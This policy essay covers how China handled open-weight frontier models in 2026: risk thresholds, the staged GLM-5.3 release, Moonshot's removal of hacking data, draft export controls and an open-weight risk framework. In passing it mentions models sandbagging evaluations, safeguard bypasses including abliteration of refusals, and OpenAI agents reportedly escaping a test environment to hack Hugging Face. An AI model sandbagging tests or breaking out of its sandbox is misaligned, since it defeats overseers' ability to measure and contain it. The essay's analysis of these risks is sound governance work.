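Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest point of agreement among the lists that name particular dangers. Cyberattacks appear in all of these lists too, but with very different thresholds. The Beijing signatories set their threshold at a system that could cause serious losses on its own, while Huang's criterion might apply to a model that finds a single flaw for a human expert to exploit. Persuasion is a separate category only in the framework. Loss of control is prominent in the Beijing statement and the framework but absent from Huang's list, which covers what people could do with the weights.

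Some of these lines are much easier to measure than others. A laboratory can count the servers a model breaks into, but it still has to estimate how much damage the same skill would do to companies with real defences. It can test a model's knowledge of pathogens, but to measure how much the model helps a beginner, the laboratory would have to compare people working with and without the model, and it could not let them finish a weapon. It can record a change of opinion more easily than it can decide whether the persuasion was fair.

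A model that deliberately does badly in tests would make all the other measurements less reliable, so a developer has reason to distrust a score that is only just low enough to permit publication.

Vague thresholds are also common outside China. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that every AI provider it examined scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The providers also rarely committed to looking for dangers not already on their lists. Any Chinese list is worth checking for the same two weaknesses. Two evaluators with the same results should reach the same decision, and the list's owner should have a way to notice dangers that nobody has yet named.

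A developer that judges its own model has the best access to it but also the most to gain from a favourable answer. The laboratory is independent of the companies whose models it tested, but it had to assess the open ones after their release and had no power to stop anyone from releasing them. A government could require tests before publication and enforce the result. It might also use that power to protect an industrial advantage or exempt a company it favours, and its officials would still need technical experts to tell them what a model can do.

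At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), voluntarily promised to set out the level of risk at which they would not go ahead with a model. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that compliance was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The laboratory and Concordia AI had by then given these companies a ready-made framework, but each company could still choose whether to use it before uploading its next model.

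## Summer and autumn 2026: Open models near the frontier

Z.ai published its next model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. By early November, Z.ai and Moonshot AI had released three more large open-weight models, and each company had publicly changed a release because of the model's cyberattack capabilities. Until then, the scientists' argument that a release cannot be undone had mostly concerned models that did not yet exist. Now companies and officials had to decide whether to apply it to finished models that had not yet been released.

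### How close the open models came

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on long tasks using software tools, at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Security researchers worried that it would make advanced hacking cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose safeguards FAR.AI had bypassed in May, was another strong open release that year.

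Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than either company's earlier models. Within a day of its launch on 16 July, it had replaced Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, at the top of a popular ranking for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) calls this a first for a Chinese model. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that a month later K3 ranked third on the broader Vals Index, behind two Claude models.

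These rankings measure how useful a model is, and a model that builds good websites may not be good at hacking. The American and British governments evaluated K3 together and found it roughly equivalent to the American frontier of about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the governments' analysis put the leading Chinese models significantly behind the best American ones in offensive cyber skills. However, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

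A gap of six months is an average, and a model can be much closer to the frontier in one skill than in others. In July, RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had used Mythos to discover old flaws in widely used software and at first gave it only to organisations it trusted. Both assessments could be right, because RANE's comparison is about finding flaws, and offensive skill also includes turning a flaw into a working attack.

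Some Chinese founders describe a much wider gap. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, had said in January that the gap in performance and computing power might not have narrowed. The Jamestown Foundation quotes both men to explain why China relies on open models. But computing power is only an input, and the finished model's tested abilities are a better guide to whether it should be released.

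### Why Beijing allowed the releases

China's government could have stopped any of these uploads. Webster, who edits a project on Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies have delayed releases before, for three to six months in 2023, while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Most of the testing those rules require still concerns political and social content. Officials therefore have a working system for approving models, but they would have to add serious tests of cyber and biological capabilities.

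They also see advantages in the permanence of open weights. A ministry, a bank or an army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that a closed Chinese model would keep data in the country and allow oversight, but its owner could still withdraw it. Users who depend on someone else's server can lose access, as happened on 12 June when the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

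Gu Lingyun, the Peking University scholar who warned in May that nobody can recall or trace published weights, saw this advantage too. At the same Supreme People's Court roundtable, Gu described China's open weights as digital infrastructure "carrying implications for sovereignty". The two remarks are consistent, since a government cannot take published weights back from criminals, but a foreign supplier cannot withdraw them either. Which of these matters more depends on what the model can do. Gu's warning is therefore better evidence that Chinese scholars recognise the problem than that they want to end open release.

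A senior engineer at Z.ai gave the Jamestown Foundation a more practical defence in July. Most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that could threaten China's national security, the engineer said, and the United States, which does have it, already has stronger models. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about an attack by the American state, but it is less reassuring about criminals who can rent computing power, and it does not address harm to people in other countries.

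Companies had their own reasons to publish. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed its leaders' minds. He thought open release made a company famous and would win over American customers who would not trust a Chinese company's online service. In July, three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers, Scientific American reports. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model on their own machines, and Moonshot sought a share of their revenue.

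### The scientists take up open weights in public

The World AI Conference in Shanghai opened the day after K3's launch. There, Concordia AI held a Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum whose speakers included Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Yoshua Bengio. Concordia AI lists open weights first among the forum's three themes, ahead of recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) and global governance. Open weights had taken up one clause of the London statement in April, and by July they had a prominent place on a public programme in China. Speaking at the forum did not commit Zhou or Xue to the London signatories' position.

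The debate continued through the autumn. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held a discussion of K3, covering how far open models could count as global public goods and what new security risks they would bring. On 30 September, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI published "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", an analysis of how China weighs the risks against the benefits.

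People inside the laboratories were also beginning to talk about the risks. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in early November, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open release could amplify AI's safety problems and said the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities. He added that closed models carry risks too. Colville reports the remarks in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, an issue of the *AI Under Heaven* newsletter. The admission is notable because DeepSeek had always been among the most committed publishers of weights, though exploring restrictions does not commit the company to adopting them.

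### GLM-5.3: a release in stages

Z.ai was the first of these companies to change a release. It staged the publication of GLM-5.3 as follows:

1. On Friday 14 August it announced the model and warned that it was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
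2. It published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking skill, so outsiders had some idea of what was coming.
3. During the two weeks, vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.
4. It then published the weights, which were due on 28 August.

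A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher saw a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

The delay itself was short. Moonshot had let eleven days pass between launching K3 and uploading its weights, apparently without giving a safety reason.

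| Model | Announced | Weights published | Interval | Stated change for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Due 28 August | 14 days | Delay for tests by security partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 5 November | 12 days | Removal of cyber-related training data |

Z.ai's contribution was how it used the delay. A delay protects people if testers can still stop or change the release, or if defenders repair the flaws the model would find. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the tests were complete, so the delay looks more like a head start for defenders than time to decide whether to publish. Two of the three protections it described, screening and monitoring, work only on a service that Z.ai runs itself.

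A two-week delay also gives defenders little time to find and repair flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's later tests of GLM-5.3 in isolated environments. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Working with human researchers, it also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Defenders had evidently not found and repaired every flaw during the delay.

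The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was also capable. Using public information about two known flaws, it combined them into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. Z.ai first offered the model anonymously as Ox Alpha and later published its 320 billion weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. People with modest hardware are more likely to run Flash than the flagship, so releasing the flagship cautiously leaves part of the risk in place if Flash can do similar work.

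Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. Its ExploitBench count is still informative because Anthropic also reported how its own model did, and Z.ai had already claimed that GLM-5.3 was very good at this.

Z.ai also set up a public ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said contained only flaws that were already public. It later took the ledger down and announced that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. A staged release depends on defenders learning about flaws before attackers do. If the findings go to the Chinese state first, defenders abroad can be less confident of hearing about them in time.

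### Moonshot removes hacking data

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October, Moonshot instead removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports.

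On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. A similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%, and the previous model had scored 33%. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points). Moonshot concluded that better programming data had made the model better at hacking in general. This fits the earlier expectation that filtering would work less well for hacking than for biology.

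The evaluation company Artificial Analysis then found that K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model on its cyber tests and never refused a question on safety grounds. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November anyway. It pointed out that Anthropic's hosted Mythos 5 was still three points ahead on an important benchmark, and argued that such tools should be available to defenders everywhere instead of being confined to a few closed systems. Open weights do help defenders. Lawfare describes a company that used an open-weight model on its own machines to respond to an attack in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

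However, Moonshot's standard is a poor measure of the added risk. A criminal who cannot access a closed model's strongest features gains nothing from them, so the relevant comparison is with the best model already available for download. By that comparison, K3.1 Pro did extend the frontier. The standard also loosens as American companies make progress, because each new closed model raises the level of hacking skill that Moonshot could publish, even if defences have not improved.

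### Did the companies follow the scientists?

Z.ai's staged release looks a lot like what the Dialogues' signatories had proposed in London four months earlier, which was to delay open weights with advanced cyber capabilities and give trusted defenders early access. Two of Z.ai's leaders had signed Dialogues statements in 2024, and the company worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open-weight models. Holding back the weights in particular would make sense only if Z.ai thought that publishing them differed from offering a service.

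But other explanations fit the same facts. Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected defenders before offering a weaker version to the public, so Z.ai had a well-known commercial example to follow. Warning that a model is too dangerous to publish immediately is also good advertising for a company that claims to rival Anthropic. And by early July, China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limits on their most advanced models, which gave Z.ai a reason to show that it could regulate itself.

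Moonshot's case is even less clear. The London signatories had recommended filtering dangerous biological texts out of the training data of open models, and Moonshot used the same method to filter out texts on hacking. The draft export controls of 16 October can hardly have caused this, because a company chooses its training data well before it announces the finished model. The summer talks or the reaction to K3 abroad could have influenced it.

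The scientists probably helped to make these steps respectable, and Z.ai's connections make some direct influence plausible. Neither company showed any sign of accepting the scientists' stronger claim, that an irreversible release needs more evidence of safety than a hosted one. Both published the weights within about two weeks of the announcement.

### Two governance frameworks

Officials had been paying attention to open models for at least a year by then. The national standards body TC260 maintains the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework with its red and yellow lines. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0, from September 2025, as evidence of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. They treat it as a roadmap for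 later standards and a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the new version responds to reasoning models and to the effect of AI on jobs, so open release is one of many concerns it covers.

A roadmap can influence what companies will later have to test, but it does not stop them from uploading model weights. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out in the year after version 2.0.

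The standards body issued version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026. Earlier that month, China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology, two of the dangers the Dialogues' scientists emphasise most. In its newsletter, Concordia AI examined the new framework for clues to China's position before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump later in the month. In his July speech, Xi had both encouraged open source and called for better measures against loss of control. Webster takes this to mean that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

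### The autumn export controls

In October the government proposed rules that deal with weights directly. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

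- **Computing power:** the developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion weights.
- **Standing:** it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as general performance or amount of use.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the computing threshold, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. The third condition is the vaguest, because rankings disagree and the draft does not specify which ones count.

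None of these conditions measures how dangerous a model is. A model with three trillion weights could have no useful knowledge of pathogens, while a much smaller one could be excellent at writing cyberattacks. ChinaTalk classifies the rules on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property, which would explain why they are based on size and rank.

Other parts of the draft come closer to the scientists' red lines. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, evades defences, escapes from sandboxes and replicates itself at high success rates, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Systems that help people discover software vulnerabilities would need a licence. The ministry's spokesperson justified the ban by saying that non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, and added that AI must always remain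 under human control.

If the ban applied to general-purpose models that can do these things among many others, it would forbid publishing the most capable programming models abroad. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggests in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the classification may depend on whether a system is made specifically or mainly for sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure. On that reading, a company could still publish a general model with the same skills.

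The ministry promised to make it easy to openly release anything that needs a licence. Companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, and the ministry said they could basically export as soon as they report. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026) reports. Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter that the controls were not the end of open weights.

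ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. A safety rule with the same exemption would create the same incentive, so a regulator who wants to prevent a dangerous release would have to either impose an interim ban or act without a long public warning.

In the meantime, the ministries required companies to register exports of the listed technologies but did not ban them. Since 16 October, companies have had to register new exports before making them, and exports already under way must also be registered. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open release. On 20 November, five days after the consultation closed, the catalogue was still a draft and the range of activities requiring registration was still unsettled, according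 to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The draft distinguishes between hosting a model and publishing its weights, as the scientists do. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app or an API would not be exporting the technology, but one that hands over the weights would be. However, the ministry is concerned with the transfer of technology abroad. An automatic licence involves no judgement about whether the model is safe, and export rules do little to stop a criminal inside China. Officials would still have a record of releases and a licensing power they could tighten later.

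### The fast-follower reply

Several Chinese experts have given Webster a reason for China not to be stricter yet. They argue that if advanced AI produces extraordinary dangers, American laboratories will probably encounter them first because their models are ahead. Chinese officials can then watch what happens and block their own companies' next releases if necessary. They might also learn from the American response how to make a model safe enough to publish.

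This policy makes sense for some dangers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and OpenAI made the incident public. Chinese developers could study what went wrong and check their own models for similar behaviour before publishing anything stronger. Z.ai's staged release may be another example of learning from the leader, if it copied Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

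A warning helps only if it comes before the weights are released. The time Americans take to discover a danger, plus the time Chinese officials take to respond, must be shorter than the gap between the two countries' models. With a six-month gap, a danger that takes four months to notice leaves officials two months to act. A danger that takes a year to notice would already be in published Chinese models by then, and officials could only block the release of later ones.

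Mythos was an easy case because Anthropic itself announced the danger, but Sheehan says the American government still stumbled through its response from April to July. An American think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had expected a Chinese model of that level in February 2027, and a founder of Z.ai had promised one by the end of 2026. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August. China's export controls were still a draft in November, when Moonshot published a model that was even stronger at cyber tasks.

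Officials may have decided that these models were safe enough, in which case the summer's releases do not show that the government ran out of time. Webster points out that China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and that an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a good model. Still, the lead in a particular skill can be much shorter than people expect, and writing a formal rule can take most of that time, though an informal order to a company would be faster.

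The reply is weakest on misuse. When an American company offers a dangerous capability only to vetted customers, criminals do not get to try it, so the absence of attacks is little evidence of what they would do with the weights. The first equally capable open-weight model gives them that chance. If that model is Chinese, China is the leader in this respect and has nobody ahead to learn from. The reply is stronger on loss of control, because a model may misbehave on its developer's own servers, where the developer can see it.

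The argument also depends on China staying behind, which neither its companies nor its government wants. If Liang is right that the country is two years behind, officials have plenty of time for now. They will have less as the gap closes, and a laboratory that takes the lead in some skill will have to discover the dangers of that skill on its own.

News of a serious incident in China may be slow to get out. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and Colville finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer said that only a major security incident could reverse Beijing's position on open weights. She expected the government to respond as it had to COVID-19 and close off access without sharing what had happened. People abroad already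 running the model would then get no warning from China.

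## November 2026: Lower thresholds for releases that cannot be undone

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, the most detailed Chinese account of the consequences of being unable to recall published weights. Its central claim is that a model can be too dangerous to publish even when its capabilities would be acceptable in a hosted service. It adapts the general framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI and covers only models at or near the frontier in skills that could do serious harm.

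Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it was helping to write rules for its own business. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, argued in July that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. A company with that view has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of open release, which makes its support for lower thresholds more convincing. It does have a reason to favor rules that are easy on publishers, so those parts of the framework deserve a closer look.

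### The controls that disappear

Tse and colleagues checked each stage of the general framework for procedures that work only while the developer can limit access to the model, monitor its use or withdraw it. The identity checks and API filters for yellow-zone models are among them. So is tracing misuse, which relies on connecting a harmful request to an account on the company's service. A company that publishes the weights has no accounts to search.

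Labels on AI-generated content also become unreliable. A host can add a hidden mark to every image or text its model produces, which helps other websites recognise it as AI-generated. But someone who runs the weights privately can leave the mark out or train the model to stop producing it. Tse and colleagues think this makes large manipulation campaigns cheaper and harder to trace. This is their main reason for linking open weights to persuasion, a danger most other Chinese proposals on weights leave out.

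Accidents are also harder to contain. Many applications may depend on the same few open models, so an undetected flaw in one model can make all the applications that use it fail in the same way at about the same time. Each company has to install any correction itself.

Tse and colleagues admit that the contrast is less clear in practice, since some hosts let customers fine-tune away the safeguards, and hosts see only part of what customers do with the answers. They say hosted models can tolerate higher thresholds, provided the company's internal governance is effective.

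### Judging a model by what others can make of it

A developer can assess a hosted model roughly as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to measure the maximum capability that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. Ordinary tests, in which evaluators ask questions and read the answers, give only a lower bound on this, because a model that refuses to give a harmful answer may still be capable of giving one.

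The developer therefore has to attack its own model. Besides fine-tuning, the framework lists pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging the model with another, and editing or steering its internal activity. Outside auditors need full access to the weights to do the same. The developer should also repeat the affected tests if it changes the training data, the model's tools or its release plan, so a safety assessment for a hosted service would not be enough if the company later decided to publish the weights.

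OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project that Xue Lan supervised at Tsinghua, summarises the results. On practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. Other leading open models did about as well, and the best models, open or closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and the company published the weights anyway. A developer can only use a worst-case measurement to decide on a release if it also knows what result would be too dangerous.

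The worst case also depends on who the attacker is. A government with as many experts and processors as Z.ai could extract a great deal from a published model, but it could also train its own, so the release might add little to its abilities. The most worrying actor is probably a team that can alter a model but not build one, especially if it shares the altered version. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. If a developer chose the attacker after testing, it could pick one whom the model would not help.

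Even a thorough attack covers only the methods the testers thought of. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A year after release, someone may find a better way to alter the model, so the developer needs a margin for methods that do not exist yet.

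### Why the threshold comes sooner

Tse and colleagues point out that publishing a model exposes it to every kind of attacker at once, from ordinary users to well-resourced organisations, with no way to exclude any of them. People will also run the model in places that the developer cannot oversee. A dangerous skill is therefore more likely to lead to harm than it would be behind a host's controls, so the risk becomes unacceptable at a lower level of skill.

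A developer setting this lower threshold could easily count the same risk twice. If it tests the model with refusals removed, the score already reflects the loss of safeguards, so the threshold should drop only because more people can use the model without supervision. If it tests the model as released, the threshold has to drop further to allow for what fine-tuning could add. The framework calls for worst-case measurement but defines its lower threshold for the model as released. A company that combined the two without noticing the mismatch could withhold a model that was safe enough to publish.

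Setting a threshold too low would at least be reversible, unlike releasing a model too early. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds might rise over time as the open-source community finds and deals with threats. The company could then publish the model it had held back, though its users would have lost some months of access.

### How much harm a society can absorb

The general framework's analysis covers environment, threat source and capability. Tse and colleagues add societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm done with AI. A release crosses the threshold if it creates more danger than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable next year.

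A model's explanation of how to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA would be much less useful to an attacker if every company selling such DNA screened its orders for dangerous sequences. A government that made screening compulsory could therefore safely tolerate a more knowledgeable model. The Dialogues' London signatories relied on the same idea when they proposed delaying releases until defenders had caught up.

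Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society. A Chinese developer might judge that Chinese hospitals and DNA suppliers are well prepared, but an attacker could order DNA in a country without screening and start an outbreak that reaches China. For a danger that crosses borders, the developer would have to consider the least prepared country where an attacker could work. A country's good defences do, however, protect its own citizens against local fraud.

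Resilience can also decline after a release. A government may cut funding for screening, or criminals may learn to evade it, and the weights will still be available.

### What each zone means for a release

The open-weight framework keeps the green, yellow and red zones but changes what they require.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm | Publishes them with documentation and follows the effects through whatever feedback it can get |
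| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and the platforms that host the files | Releases them in stages, gives them to vetted researchers or approved users, or hosts the model while it evaluates publication |
| Red | The model crosses one of the general framework's red lines | Suspends or postpones release until it has reassessed the model |

Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, so a model near the frontier belongs in the green zone only if it would be acceptable with no refusals.

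The yellow-zone options differ greatly in how much the developer can undo later. Tse and colleagues still leave the choice to the developer and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

They present GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of this approach, but do not say which zone the model was in. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, later altered the model with a technique called abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. Kumari reports that this weakened the model's refusals but left it able to do most of its normal tasks. By the framework's standard, Z.ai should have published the weights without restrictions only if the altered version was also acceptable. Z.ai may have judged that it was, but two weeks of testing by security partners does not show how it reached that judgement.

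### When a published model proves too dangerous

If a developer moves a model into the red zone after publishing it, Tse and colleagues turn to "ecosystem-level responses", which are measures taken by everyone else who handles the model. Websites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope become the main remaining point of control. They could check who downloads a model, remove dangerous derivatives and pass on warnings. Researchers can sometimes infer a derivative's original model even if the uploader does not name it, which would help websites find altered copies under new names.

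A developer can also look for indirect signs of misuse. If criminals try a new kind of fraud on its hosted service, others are probably trying it on downloaded copies. Companies could share such observations and respond to incidents together. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that skilled users can defeat methods for tracing models and that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. It is also unsettled who is responsible when a modified model does harm.

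All of this mainly affects people who still need to download the model or who share it publicly. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If the hackers were running their own copies, neither DeepSeek nor Hugging Face could have stopped them by removing the files. Defenders could still repair the software flaws the hackers exploited, so resilience matters even more after a bad release than before it.

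### An example in place of a number

The framework contains no numerical threshold. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models, and they recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four considerations. However, on the need for a different margin of safety, they cite a 2025 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Raman, Madkour and colleagues propose that the threshold for open weights might be halfway to the level of human experts.

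That figure would be hard to apply. On OpenAI's biology test, open models were already close to expert level in 2025, so they would have crossed it, although a good test score is not the same as the ability to make a weapon. But Raman and colleagues also say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it, and a holistic judgement does not meet that standard.

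The author's own example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much irreversibility alone can lower a threshold. Suppose misuse of a model does one unit of harm a month. If the model is hosted, the company repairs it after one month, and the total harm is 1 unit. If the weights are public, the release keeps adding harm until somebody else publishes an equally capable model, because criminals could then do the same damage with that model. That might happen after 6 months, for a total of 6 units. If it still hasn't happened after 36 months, the total by then is 36 units.

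| Case | Months of added harm | Total at 1 unit a month | Monthly harm that keeps the total at 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, repaired after a month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open, equal open model after 6 months | 6 | 6 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |
| Open, no equal open model within 36 months | 36 | 36 | 1/36, or about 0.03 |

If society will accept a total of 1 unit of harm, the tolerable monthly harm is 1 unit divided by the number of months. The developer will not know in advance how many months there will be. If it considers 6 and 36 months equally likely, the average is 21 months, and the tolerable monthly harm is about 0.05 units.

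A developer can measure capability much more easily than harm, and harm may not rise with capability in a simple way. If monthly harm grew tenfold with each step in capability, reducing the allowed monthly harm to a thirty-sixth would lower the capability threshold by only about one and a half steps. If harm grew more slowly, the threshold would have to fall further. Nobody knows this relationship well, which is a good reason for the framework not to state a precise number.

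The example favors open release by assuming the same monthly harm in both cases, although a host's filters should prevent some misuse. It also assumes that the host notices the problem and acts within a month, which favors hosting. If the host took six months, the hosted model would do as much damage as an open release where an equal rival appears after six months.

Six months may be too long for hacking. Only ten weeks separated the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights from the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on one set of cyber tests. A dangerous skill in biology could remain unmatched for much longer if other developers filtered their training data to prevent it. A careless release would therefore add more harm when other developers showed more restraint.

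### One small step after another

The case for withholding a model is weaker when a similarly capable one is already available, because releasing it adds less risk. Tse and colleagues accept that the added risk is minimal if a model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

Yet they also scale their precautions by how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. An open model well behind the best closed one could still be the most dangerous model a criminal can get, so for misuse this approach has the same weakness as Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5.

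The comparison with existing open models can understate the harm from a series of small releases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers publish a slightly better model every two months for three years, and that each raises the monthly harm by 0.1 units. Each is the best available for only two months, so it appears to add just 0.2 units, well below the tolerable total of 1, and all eighteen releases appear to add 3.6. But monthly harm rises from 0.1 to 1.8 units, and the total over the three years is 34.2 units, nearly as much as from the single large release in the first example.

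Counting the harm from each release only until the next one appears therefore misses about nine-tenths of it. Every developer can truthfully say that withholding its model would have made little difference, because another would have followed within two months. Raman and colleagues describe judging each open release against the one before as a "slippery slope". They would let a developer compare a model with internet searches, a baseline that does not rise with every new release.

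Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can compound, and want developers to review periodically whether the trend has shifted the threshold for release. They do not say how often, or what a developer should do if the trend is alarming but its own model adds almost no risk. A government or an industry body could set a baseline, such as the open models available on a particular date, and measure every later release against it.

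In Europe, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already proposed that developers openly release advanced models only when they have credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. This would make it harder to use a competitor's earlier release as an excuse, because a developer would have to show that its model is safe, not just that it adds little harm. The paper also observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This remains true under any voluntary framework.

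### What defenders and researchers gain

Tse and colleagues begin with the benefits of open weights and return to them when they discuss release decisions. They say open weights make research easier, allow more realistic tests in which testers use the same tools as attackers, and enable versions for languages that large companies neglect. They also cite an article by Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, among other work, for the view that openness helps safety because outsiders find and repair flaws sooner. Xue has signed three of the Dialogues' statements, so a scientist can support red lines for AI and still think that openness often makes it safer. Tse and colleagues add that these benefits depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

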